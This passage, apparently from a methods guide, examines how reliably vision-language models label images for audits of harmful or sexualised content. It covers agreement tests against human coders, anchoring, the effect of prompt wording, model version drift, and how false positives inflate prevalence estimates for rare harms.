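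*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a successor that does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and recalculates alpha. By default, the model passes if the data indicate that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that always answers "no" should do badly on this test. If three coders agreed perfectly on 1,000 images with 10 positives, replacing one label per image with the program's would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.50.

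The team ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets, five of which contained images. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. One image collection also had an independent set of correct labels, so the team could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

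Both tests compare the model only with the humans on the panel. When Parikh ran the earlier version, four of the six models passed against the coders' original labels. After adjudication made the human labels more consistent, no single model passed, although the models' labels had not changed. Omar and colleagues found that even random labels begin to pass once human alpha drops below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. An alpha of 0.2 is the minimum for a meaningful result, but it is far too low for publishing a count. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test cannot detect an error that the model shares with the humans. A pass justifies letting the model stand in for one more coder, but the auditor still needs the model's sensitivity and false positive rate to interpret the total.

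### Two shortcuts

Labelling from scratch is slow, so teams often let a model propose labels and ask people to confirm or correct them. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,157 image-text pairs scored on social values such as peace and justice. Three VLMs each annotated every pair three times, a majority vote combined the nine results, and eight trained people checked every item against the original content. This approach is defensible because scoring 72 indicators per item from scratch would have been a huge job, and tired coders miss things that a model catches.

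The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion after seeing it. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which suggestions from a language model shifted the labels people gave in subjective tasks. Using such labels for evaluation can make the model look better than it is. The earlier confusion matrix for 1,000 images, with 45 false positives and 10 misses, illustrates how large the effect could be. If reviewers accept the model's label for 18 of the false positives and 4 of the misses, its measured precision rises from 67% to 80% and its sensitivity from 90% to 95%. If they review only the images that the model marked positive, they will never see the misses, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%.

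Parikh's adjudication carried the same risk, since at least three of the six models had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks that Parikh accepted. There is some evidence that the suggestions helped. Parikh adjudicated before the second human coder began, and that coder never saw the models' marks, yet kappa between the two people rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80 on the two codes to which adjudication had added the most marks. The models had apparently proposed marks that another attentive reader would also make. An auditor can run a similar check by having separate coders label a random subset without suggestions. If their labels match the assisted ones, using the assisted labels is defensible; otherwise, the unassisted labels should be the reference.

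A more radical shortcut is to let models supply the reference labels. Haman did this in ContentBench, a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research in five categories, including sincere praise and sarcastic criticism. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Haman kept only posts to which those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 independently gave the same label, then read all 1,000 with their labels. The best of 59 models agreed with 97 to 99% of these labels, or slightly more, while a small model that runs on an ordinary computer identified only 4% of the hardest sarcasm.

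In defence, Haman argues that human references have faults too. Small teams often double-code a subset and leave the rest to one person, without recording that person's reasons, and simulations by Song and colleagues suggest that flawed human labels can lead to wrong conclusions about a classifier. Requiring unanimity keeps the clear cases, so a model that gets one wrong has probably made a real mistake. Haman also states that the scores measure agreement with a documented procedure and do not prove parity with trained human coders.

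Using the unanimous labels of a jury of models as the reference is a good way to compare cheap models with one another, but it has two serious drawbacks for an audit. Discarding every image on which the models differ removes the borderline cases that the company will contest, so error rates on the remaining images are a poor guide to error rates on the full collection. And if all the models in the jury make the same mistake, such as treating a degrading edit of a clothed woman as harmless, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. One person reviewing the finished labels may not notice the mistake, especially since seeing those labels can anchor that person's judgment. A jury of models is more useful to an auditor for choosing which images people should look at first.

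### When coders keep disagreeing

Coders still disagree about some images even with clear rules and good training. One coder may see a fashion photograph where another sees a woman presented for other people's sexual interest, and both can justify their label using the codebook. Haim and colleagues summarise an argument by Baden and colleagues that such cases are "valid disagreement", because the content has more than one meaning and the split among coders records that correctly. Forcing a single label on this content makes the data more consistent but less accurate.

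When coders disagree, an auditor first has to rule out carelessness. Showing coders some of the same images again a few weeks later reveals who contradicts their own earlier labels. Asking each coder which rule they applied reveals coding mistakes and gaps in the codebook. If they still disagree, it is worth checking who is on each side. Calderon and colleagues note that the person who recognises offensive content is often a lone dissenter from an underrepresented group. On a panel of three, a majority vote would always discard that person's judgement.

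Models can reproduce the majority's view. Omar and colleagues examined ratings of chatbot safety from people in 13 demographic groups. Four models passed their test when it pooled all the raters, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. An audit of sexualised images could run the same check for women and men, or for people from targeted communities, provided each group supplies at least three labels per image.

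*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting the headline figure as a range, with every ambiguous item counted as negative at the lower end and as positive at the upper end. In the example with 99% agreement, each coder would have reported a prevalence of 1%, even though they disagreed on 10 of the 15 images that at least one of them had marked. Suppose a review finds that three of those 10 were clear positives that one coder had missed, one was a plain mistake, and six remain open to both readings. There are then 5 + 3 = 8 clear positives, and the prevalence in the sample lies between 0.8% and 1.4%. Reviewers in doubt should call an image ambiguous, because overusing that label only widens the range, while underusing it makes the range misleadingly narrow. For collections too large to review, disagreement among several models can serve as a rough guide to ambiguity,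 corrected using a random subset that people have checked.

The range accounts only for ambiguity, not for sampling error, and it depends on the labels for clear images being right. An auditor should publish it with the alpha from before adjudication, the number and background of the coders, and the shares of images marked by all, most, and at least one of them. If a regulator or a newspaper wants one number, the auditor can give the majority figure, as long as the rule was chosen before coding began and the range is reported next to the figure.

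## How closely vision-language models match human coders

Several research teams have compared labels from vision-language models with existing human labels for the same images. Agreement depends heavily on the category. The same model can count the people in a photograph well but do barely better than chance at recognising what the photograph symbolises.

These studies often report recall and precision for each category. Recall divided by precision gives the model's count as a multiple of the true count. An auditor who publishes a count needs this ratio more than the F1. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.667 = 1.35.

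### Climate images from X

Prasse and colleagues tested six VLMs and 15 CLIP-type models on two sets of images. Experts had coded the smaller set of 1,038 images, mostly from popular posts. The larger set has 1.2 million images, and workers checked the labels of 50,000. The labels cover five dimensions: animals, climate action, consequences of climate change, setting, and type of image. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, one of Google's cheaper models, scored highest on all five in both sets. Its accuracy on the larger set, averaged with equal weight for each category, ranged from 0.61 for setting to 0.76 for animals.

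That is too low to trust the label on any single image, but the team argues that the overall shares can still be right. They compare shares using total variation distance, the fraction of labels that would have to change category for the model's shares to match the reference shares. The last column below shows a baseline calculated from their category sizes, which is the distance for a program that gives every image the most common label.

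| Dimension | Accuracy, larger set | Distance, expert-coded set | Distance, larger set | Baseline, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Image type | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Climate action | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Setting | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Consequences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The argument holds for image type, where the model is far better than the baseline. It also holds for animals, although the baseline does well there too because 94% of those images show no animal. For climate action and consequences, a program that always answered "none" would have come closer to the true shares than the best model did. The published figures are not entirely consistent. The team's results for individual categories imply distances of about 0.31 for climate action and 0.63 for consequences, and an average accuracy of 0.67 for animals.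 If these numbers are correct, the baseline still does better than the model on both climate dimensions.

A small distance can also hide large errors in individual categories. The distance for image type is only 0.09, but recall and precision imply that the model counted 63% too many posters and a third too few illustrations. Among animals, it counted 39% too few fish and 41% too many invertebrates. Such errors are acceptable to a researcher checking whether most climate images are photographs, but not to someone estimating how common one particular kind of image is, as auditors usually are.

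Many of the model's confusions run in one direction, so they accumulate as the collection grows, although Prasse and colleagues describe the errors as non-systematic where the shares match well. The model labelled pets as farm animals but not farm animals as pets. It also put a third of the images without any climate action into "other climate action", and gave the catch-all label "other setting" to only 2% of the images that belonged there.

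The claim that researchers can track trends remains untested, because the team compared shares pooled over four years and did not check whether the model's shares rose and fell with the true ones. Even if the model's error rates stay constant, they can make a trend look much smaller than it is. The model's false positive rate on consequences is 69%, so a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of about 3, even if the model caught every image that shows a consequence.

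The reference labels in the larger set also started out as model output. An early version of Gemini described each image, and Llama 3, a language model from Meta, converted the descriptions into labels. Three workers then confirmed or rejected each label, which they saw printed on the image. The team scored models only on confirmed labels. About a third of the labels for setting and over a quarter of those for type failed this check, so the test excluded images that the early Gemini had got wrong, and other models got no credit if they could label those images correctly. Anchoring may have led workers to accept labels they would not have chosen themselves.

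A Gemini model's first place is therefore a little suspicious, but the ranking is probably sound because the same model also led on the smaller set, which experts had labeled by hand. Its kappa there was 0.84 to 0.89 on the images added for this study. The scores are less certain, since most models scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the expert-coded set. The team attributes this mainly to popular images being easier, and partly to how the labels were made.

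### From counting people to reading symbols

In *Visual Framing in the AI Era*, Damanhoury, Winkler and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of 7,292 images from magazines and newsletters that al-Qaeda and ISIS published between 2009 and 2020. Thirteen trained coders labelled the images with a codebook that three of them had revised until intercoder agreement (kappa) exceeded 0.80 on every variable. Kappa averaged 0.91 across all variables. The researchers then sent each image to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a prompt adapted from the codebook.

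| What the coder decides | Kappa between humans | F1 of GPT-4o | Alpha, GPT-4o with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are shown | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Whether there is destruction | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Gaze, posture, expression, camera angle and distance | 0.87 to 0.96 | about 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Whether people are dead or about to die | 0.93 | 0.52 | not given |
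| Which side the fighters are on | 0.92 | 0.38 | about 0.30 |
| Whether the image shows state-building | 0.91 | about 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.24 while human agreement hardly changes. Even the categories in the top rows look weaker on alpha. For these categories, most images are coded "absent", and Damanhoury and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated the agreement.

Cultural knowledge partly explains the difference between the model's labels and the human coders'. A model can detect bottles of alcohol and piles of cigarettes in a fire, but the coders knew that ISIS used such pictures to advertise its moral policing. A raised index finger stands for monotheism in Islam. Militants in these magazines make the gesture, but so do devout Muslims with no link to extremism and footballers celebrating a goal. The coders included researchers from the Middle East, and when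 the pilot coders disagreed because of their backgrounds, the team favoured the Middle Eastern reading because the main audience was Middle Eastern. GPT-4o worked only from brief definitions.

The coders also had more information than GPT-4o, which received only the image. They read the tagline and the surrounding text to decide whether a fighter belonged to the group or to its enemies. When the uniform doesn't show which side a fighter is on, the image fails Pipal and colleagues' test of representation sufficiency, and a better model would not help. The human kappa of 0.92 is therefore an unfair target for a model given only the image. A fairer comparison would have some coders label the images without the text, which would show how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from the model.

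The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. The human codebook had one code for extremist militants and another for enemy militants. The prompt separated members of "group A", with ISIS as the example, from members of other armed groups. Taken literally, this puts al-Qaeda's fighters in the same category as the soldiers they were fighting, and nearly half the images came from al-Qaeda publications. Another rule required the model to skip the "about to die" question whenever it had found no death in the image, but the human coders also counted pictures of weapons as implying death, and they found some form of the "about to die" theme in 75% of the images. The published scores therefore measure GPT-4o together with this prompt, and a pilot on a few dozen images could have revealed both problems.

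In an audit, the label "sexualised" is closer to the bottom of this table than to the top, because it depends on gaze, pose, expression and what the picture implies about the person shown. High accuracy at finding people or swimwear is therefore poor evidence that a model can apply the whole definition.

### Campaign photographs and WhatsApp messages

Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2025), in *GPT-4o for Visual Political Communication*, found a similar spread in more ordinary images. They sampled 1,074 Instagram images that German parties and leading candidates had posted before the 2021 election, and sorted them into types such as campaign events and media appearances. In two trial runs, their non-expert coders reached alphas of only 0.29 and 0.37. The researchers then replaced the list of types with a decision tree of nine yes-or-no questions, and alphas on the individual questions ranged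 from 0.66 to 0.86.

With the decision tree in its prompt, GPT-4o labelled 82% of the images correctly. F1 was 0.90 for campaign events and 0.89 for collages, but 0.51 for behind-the-scenes pictures. Identifying behind-the-scenes pictures is partly a matter of interpretation, and human coders also agreed least on them. The model found 68% of these pictures, but only 41% of the images it gave this label belonged there, so its count was about 66% too high. It undercounted pictures of politicians meeting voters by a third.

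These results somewhat overstate how closely the models match human coders, because the researchers removed images that the coders were unsure about or that the tree could not classify, about 9% of the sample. This was reasonable, since those images had no correct label to compare with the model's. But an auditor's collection also contains such images, and the model will label them.

Achmann-Denkler and colleagues suggest using the model to code the two image types it handles well, which make up about 69% of the images, and having people code the rest. This division is sensible, and an auditor could adapt it by having people review every image outside the categories where the model has proved reliable. People would still need to check a random sample of the remaining images, because they would otherwise miss any harmful images that the model had wrongly placed in those categories.

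*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Nemani and Garimella collected WhatsApp messages from volunteers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh during the 2024 election, and had 40 local people label 16,379 texts, images and videos, with at least three people labelling each item. F1 against the majority label was 0.67 for political content and 0.53 for news, but 0.29 for hateful content, 0.26 for misleading claims and 0.16 for casteist content.

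Several things besides the models' ability lower these scores. Agreement among the human annotators was low (alpha was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5), so the reference labels were unstable. Some local annotators treated content as ordinary that the researchers considered plainly hateful. Annotators could scroll through the surrounding chat, whereas the prompt for caste content covers only the single item. That prompt also defines any reference to caste as casteist, which would include a news report condemning discrimination. Only about one item in 56 was positive for caste, which lowers precision for any labeler that produces false positives.

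The scores are also hard to attribute to any one model or medium, because they pool text, images and video, which different models labelled. Only 5,947 of the items were images. Nemani and Garimella say they trained no model on the human labels, yet they describe the same F1 figures as results of training. The ranking of the categories is believable because it agrees with the other studies, but 0.29 is not a reliable estimate of how well a VLM recognises a hateful image.

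The models did better on messages that WhatsApp had tagged as forwarded many times, perhaps because such messages are more explicit. Accuracy was also higher for popular images on X. An auditor who validates a model on the most widely shared posts will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy on the rest.

### Wording and step-by-step questions

Longer definitions do not always help. *Can Large Language Models Grasp Concepts in Visual Content?* (Liu, Su and Seth, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, on 725 frames from YouTube videos on depression. The study used four prompts, from a bare question to a detailed definition with an invitation to consider other cases. No prompt was best for all four concepts. The definition of "presenting", a style in which somebody delivers information, mentioned slides and graphics. Given that definition, the model rejected a captioned frame because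 it contained neither, although it had labelled the same frame correctly with the bare question.

If a prompt illustrates "sexualised" with swimwear, a model may treat swimwear as a requirement and miss a degrading picture of somebody fully clothed. The model can repeat that mistake on every similar image, so a codebook needs to state whether each example is an illustration or a requirement.

Minor rewording seems to matter less. Prasse and colleagues had a model paraphrase their prompts and found little variation for most of the VLMs they tested. The exception was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Its results varied so much between paraphrases that its average fell below that of an 8-billion-parameter version. An auditor can run the same check by labelling a few hundred images with three to five versions of the prompt and reporting the spread in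 the count.

Nemani and Garimella used a program to search for better prompt wording, with about 5,000 labelled examples for each task, and found no meaningful gain. They used a small text model, so the result may not hold for VLMs. Still, it suggests that an auditor with a poor F1 should check the definition and the human labels before spending weeks on the prompt.

Asking a model to reason in steps mostly lowered accuracy in two of these studies. When Prasse and colleagues added an instruction to think carefully step by step, scores fell on most dimensions. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues gave GPT-4o the decision tree one question at a time, as they had with the human coders. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 82% when the whole tree was in one prompt and 81% with plain descriptions of the types.

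When questions are asked in sequence, early mistakes can affect later answers. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers eight in a row correctly only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The human coders answered the same questions, but three people voted at each branch.

This doesn't rule out Pita's advice to split a construct into parts. In a decision tree, one wrong answer can block the right label, but separate answers combined afterwards can tolerate a single mistake. The one-at-a-time method was also more cautious than the single prompt. It sent 93 images to a "review" category, compared with 21, and its precision on behind-the-scenes pictures was 0.64, compared with 0.41. An auditor with people available to check doubtful images may prefer it despite its lower score.

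It is also unclear how far these results apply to models that reason at length before they answer. Prasse and colleagues left Gemini at its default of minimal thinking and GPT-5.4 mini at its default of none. They did test adding a sentence to the prompt, but that is different from switching on a model's built-in reasoning. The only safe way to choose a setting is to compare both on human-labelled images from the collection being studied.

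### Text inside the image

Many images on social media contain text, which a VLM also reads. Liu and colleagues found that when the overlaid text and the picture conflicted, LLaVA-1.6 tended to follow the text. For one frame, it described a still image as not in itself interactive but treated the caption as a sign of interaction. They suggest this is because the model was trained on far more text than images. Their evidence is the model's explanations for its labels, which may not reflect how it produced them.

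Whether it is an error to label an image by the text in it depends on the codebook. The workers who checked the climate labels had instructions to accept a label if the image or any text in it referred to the category, so a screenshot that mentions polar bears counts as "polar bear". This rule is reasonable for a study of public debate, but an audit of sexualised images that used it could count a news screenshot about such images as one of them. The model could also miss a harmful picture if a caption presents it as a joke or an advertisement.

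To go beyond the no-image control described earlier, an auditor can test the effect of overlaid text by covering the writing in a hundred images and running the model again. If the codebook says that only the picture counts, the labels should stay the same. Swapping captions between harmful and harmless images is a harder test.

In some pipelines, the labelling model works from a written description instead of the image. Nemani and Garimella had models describe each image and video, and a text model then assigned a topic from the description. This makes it easy to compare images with text messages, but the text model cannot recover a gesture or expression that the description omits. The researchers also warn that errors in the descriptions could affect every later step. Omissions may matter little for broad topics such as commerce or politics, but judgments about sexualisation often depend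 on details like gestures and expressions.

### Uneven errors

A model's average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 images of men and 1,000 of women, and 100 in each set are truly sexualised. The model finds 90 of the 100 in both sets. But it also wrongly labels 5% of the other images of men and 15% of the other images of women as sexualised, perhaps because it mistakes ordinary summer clothes for sexualised dress. In total, it labels 135 images of men and 225 of women as sexualised. The audit would therefore report 67% more sexualised images of women than of men, although the true numbers are equal and the model's sensitivity is the same for both groups.

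These comparisons between models and human coders provide little evidence on the size of such gaps. Damanhoury and colleagues, for example, left gender out because nearly everyone in the magazines was male. An auditor who compares groups will need enough human-labelled images of each group to measure its error rates separately.

This problem is most serious when the finding is itself a difference between groups. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025), four VLMs coded 396 AI-generated images of 12 countries for political symbols, such as flags, and cultural ones, such as ethnic clothing. Zhao and Liu conclude that image generators represent the United States and Britain politically and other countries through their traditions. They may well be right, but if the coding models call clothing traditional more readily in a picture of India than in one of Germany, part of the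 measured difference comes from those models rather than from the image generators.

Zhao and Liu used models from four developers so that the quirks of any one would matter less, and they added expert validation. Several models can still share a bias, so the most useful check on such a conclusion is the models' agreement with human experts, measured separately for each country.

### Old models and changing models

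Each of these results belongs to one model, and often to an old one.

| Study | Model used to label images | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | Published in 2025 |
| Achmann-Denkler and colleagues | GPT-4o, version of 6 August 2024 | Published in 2025 |
| Damanhoury and colleagues | GPT-4o | Published in 2026 |
| Nemani and Garimella | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Analysis in October 2025 |
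| Zhao and Liu | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL | Autumn 2025 |
| Prasse and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite (best of six VLMs) | February and March 2026 |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the most recent one used cheaper models. A current leading model would probably score higher, particularly on posture, gaze and symbols. It would still lack the information in a missing caption, and the reliability of the human labels would still limit how closely it could match them. The older scores are useful for identifying difficult categories, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether a current model is good enough.

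Progress creates a difficulty of its own for anyone who measures the same platform repeatedly. A provider can update the model behind a familiar name, and the labels may change with it. Suppose 10% of a platform's images are sexualised in both January and June. In January the model has the error rates of the earlier example and reports 13.5%. By June an update has cut the false positive rate from 5% to 2%:

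0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108

The audit now reports 10.8%. The company can claim that its new safeguards reduced the problem by a fifth, even though only the auditor's model improved.

The first precaution is to record the exact model version. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues reported using a dated release of GPT-4o; the name "GPT-4o" alone could refer to any of several releases. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. This makes repeated runs more alike, but results can still change when the version changes.

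Once a provider retires a fixed version of its model, nobody can reproduce the labels. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an auditor can keep a copy and give it to a critic. In some cases, the loss of accuracy is small. Prasse and colleagues put the gap between Gemini and the best open-weight model at 0 to 8%, depending on the dimension.

If an auditor has to switch models, both versions should label the same images. Running the June model on the January images in the example would give 10.8% again, and the apparent improvement would disappear. This only works if the auditor has kept the January images, which is not always lawful. A smaller substitute is to keep a permanent set of human-labelled images and have every new version relabel them.

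Mixing models within one study creates the same problem, even when no time has passed. Nemani and Garimella used Gemini 2.5 Pro for videos that had gone viral and a cheaper model for the rest, to save money. Any difference in accuracy between viral and other videos may therefore be due to the models. Their images are safer to compare, since one model labelled them all. In the climate study, an early version of Gemini could not describe some of the images, so a later version did. If those images had something in common, such as violence or nudity, the model would change along with the content.

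Freezing the model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the images change. LLaVA-1.6 had trouble with cartoons, memes and drawings. If a platform's users moved from edited photographs to drawn images, a model with the same weakness would miss more harmful images each month, and the count would fall even though the number of harmful images stayed level. An auditor who publishes a trend therefore needs a new sample of each round's images, labelled by both humans and the model version used in that round.

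## Why test accuracy does not carry over to rare harms

Researchers usually test a labeler on test sets in which the category of interest is fairly common, because they would learn little from a test set with three positives. On a platform, the same category may make up less than one image in a hundred. Precision then drops even if the model's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. These rates rarely stay the same, because the harmless images on a platform differ from those in a test set.

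### False positives in a mostly harmless collection

As in the example of 1,000 images, the apparent prevalence is the sum of the true positives and the false positives, each as a share of the whole collection:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 images, of which 500 (0.5%) are harmful, and a model with a sensitivity of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. The model finds 335 of the 500 harmful images, but it also marks about 1,490 of the 99,500 harmless ones as harmful. The auditor would report a prevalence of 1.8%, nearly four times the true figure, and more than four in five of the marked images would be harmless. The next table keeps these error rates and varies only the true prevalence.

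| True prevalence | Reported prevalence | Reported divided by true | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.7 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.7 | 18% |
| 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 0.73 | 92% |
| 50% | 34.3% | 0.69 | 98% |

If a company cut the share of harmful images from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reported figure would fall only from 1.8% to 1.6%, and most readers would conclude that nothing had changed.

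*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem. Every day the company samples content that users have seen, has a multimodal language model label it, and estimates the share of views that went to violations. Dobi and colleagues show that, in relative terms, missed violations can lower the estimate by no more than the miss rate, whereas false positives can inflate it without limit as violations become rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's positives wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum.

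Common categories suffer far less. The two kinds of error cancel when the false positives equal the misses, which happens at a prevalence of

false positive rate / (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate)

For the model in the table, false positives and missed images cancel out when the true rate is 0.015 / 0.345, or 4.3%. Above that rate the model undercounts, but never by more than a third of the true figure. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it would report 46% when the true rate is 50%, which is close enough for many purposes. If a chatbot produces sexualised images in bulk, as auditors reported of Grok, false positives are less of a problem for that category than for a rarer one, such as images that appear to show minors.

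Many harms on large platforms have a prevalence far below 4%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that in the second quarter of 2026 the prevalence on Facebook was 0.07 to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20 to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. These are the company's own estimates of what users saw after moderation. If the true prevalence were 0.075%, the model in the table would report about 1.5%, which is 20 times too high. To produce only one false positive for every ten true positives, it could wrongly mark as harmful only about one harmless image in 20,000. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) raises the same problem for software that looks for accounts linked to child sexual abuse, which are probably orders of magnitude rarer than abusive accounts in general.

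At such levels, a modest change in labelling practice can look like a change in the platform's content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and said that views of such content had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported increases in several categories and attributed them largely to new reviewer training and workflows. An outside auditor could not have checked either explanation.

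### What F1 leaves out

The previous section used recall divided by precision to compare a model's count with the true one. With true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and misses, or false negatives (FN), the ratio follows in one line:

reported / true = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = [TP / (TP + FN)] / [TP / (TP + FP)] = recall / precision

F1 stays the same if recall and precision swap values, so it cannot show whether the count is too high or too low. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72 and flags 50% too many images. If the two values are swapped, F1 is still 0.72, but the count is a third too low. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, reports the gap in prevalence separately because the cities involved cared whether a monitoring tool inflated the rate of hostile posts.

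*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends publishing the false positive rate and the miss rate, and warns that a prevalence error near zero may mean that opposite errors have cancelled. Cancellation is a poor basis for repeated audits because it depends on the true prevalence. The model in the table estimates prevalence exactly when the true figure is 4.3%, but if the company reduced that figure to 0.5%, the model would overstate it almost fourfold.

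Recall and precision also have to come from the same sample. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the default moderation of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. It found a precision of 0.837 among 1,000 posts the service had labelled, and a recall of 0.222 among 1,000 random posts. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the number of posts labelled is 27% of the number of harmful posts. In the random sample alone, the figure was 22%, because the service had labelled 6 posts, all correctly, and 27 were harmful. The difference is small here, but it may be much larger if an auditor takes precision from one study and recall from another.

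### ModerationBench

Several of the same researchers built ModerationBench, a collection of nearly 4,000 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, to test whether VLMs could do the moderating. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, divided it into four subsets of about 1,000 posts each:

- Moderated posts had already received a label from Bluesky's service, in roughly equal numbers for nine labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat".
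- Near-moderated posts had no label but closely resembled the moderated ones. The researchers found them by a similarity search through 40 million posts.
- Random posts were a uniform sample of everything that users had posted.
- Safe posts came from verified accounts of organisations such as newsrooms, universities and government bodies.

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post as safe or unsafe. They talked through some of their disagreements on the random posts, and a third researcher decided the rest. Their kappa of 0.813 is respectable, but it pools all four subsets. They disagreed on 163 moderated posts, 120 near-moderated posts, no safe posts and 31 random posts, which is more than the 27 random posts that were finally labelled unsafe. If each coder had marked 27 of the random posts as unsafe, kappa for that set would have been about 0.41, and if each had marked 40,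 about 0.60. The reference labels are therefore least reliable in the random set, which most resembles the content of a platform.

The main commercial models in the test were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Newer releases have since overtaken both. The table shows Gemini's scores when its prompt contained Bluesky's full policy. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Subset | Unsafe according to the coders | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
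|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 | about 68% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 | about 12% |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 | about 1.3% |
| Safe | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |

The F1 of 0.92 on moderated posts is only slightly above the 0.91 that a program would score by marking every post as unsafe, because 83.7% of these posts are unsafe. Shieldstral, a small model built for moderation, also scored 0.91 on them. On the random posts, Shieldstral's F1 was 0.13, and it marked 34% of them as unsafe.

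The scores for the random set appear to leave out posts with video, which the study did not evaluate. Every published recall for that set is a whole number divided by 24, and the flagging rates fit a total of 988 posts, so the scored set probably contained 24 unsafe posts out of 988 (2.4%). On those counts, Gemini flagged 29 posts, 16 of them correctly, and GPT-5.6 flagged 45, 14 of them correctly. An auditor would have reported a prevalence of 2.9% using Gemini and 4.6% using GPT-5.6. In the full random set, 2.7% of posts were unsafe, and the same ratios of flagged to unsafe posts would give estimates of 3.3% and 5.1%.

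F1 can stay almost the same even when a model marks many more posts, as GPT-5.6 did in another version of the test. In that version, Majumdar and colleagues gave the models examples of earlier moderation decisions instead of the detailed policy. GPT-5.6's F1 on the random posts went from 0.41 to 0.42, while the share of posts it marked rose from 4.6% to 7.8%, which is more than three times the true share.

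With so few unsafe posts, these results are imprecise. Gemini's recall of 16 out of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 82%. The interval for GPT-5.6, which found two fewer, is 39% to 76%, so the test does not establish which model misses fewer unsafe posts. Estimating a recall of about 67% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 85 unsafe posts. To find that many, an auditor would have to label about 3,500 random posts at a prevalence of 2.4%, or 17,000 at 0.5%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the rarer the content, the harder it is to estimate its share precisely.

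Uncertainty about the false positive rate is more damaging than uncertainty about recall, even though its interval is narrower. Gemini wrongly marked 13 of 964 safe posts, for an interval of 0.8% to 2.3%. Suppose an auditor used Gemini on a platform where 0.5% of posts are harmful. The share of posts the auditor would expect it to flag ranges only from 1.6% to 1.8% as recall varies across its interval, but from 1.1% to 2.6% as the false positive rate varies across its own. Dobi and colleagues therefore make sure that their human checks include many harmless items. Auditors tend to include few, because harmful images seem more interesting to check.

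An audit of images should not reuse any of these rates. An earlier description of the *ModerationBench* dataset lists only 320 media files for the 1,000 random posts, so at least two thirds of those posts had no picture or video. The results for the random posts are therefore largely about text.

### How the policy text changed the count

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt contained. The shortest version defined the labels in 242 words. Longer versions added the platform's reasons for its rules (1,574 words), detailed rules on what each label covers (1,198 words), or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. An auditor who used only the short definitions could therefore have reported about twice the prevalence with the same model and posts.

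Longer definitions did not reliably help in the studies of the previous section. They probably helped here because many of the added rules were exceptions, such as allowing crude language that expresses exasperation and does not attack anyone. Such exceptions remove false positives, which is what is needed when a category is rare. The prompt for an audit of sexualised images could similarly include rules for swimming competitions, breastfeeding and medical photographs.

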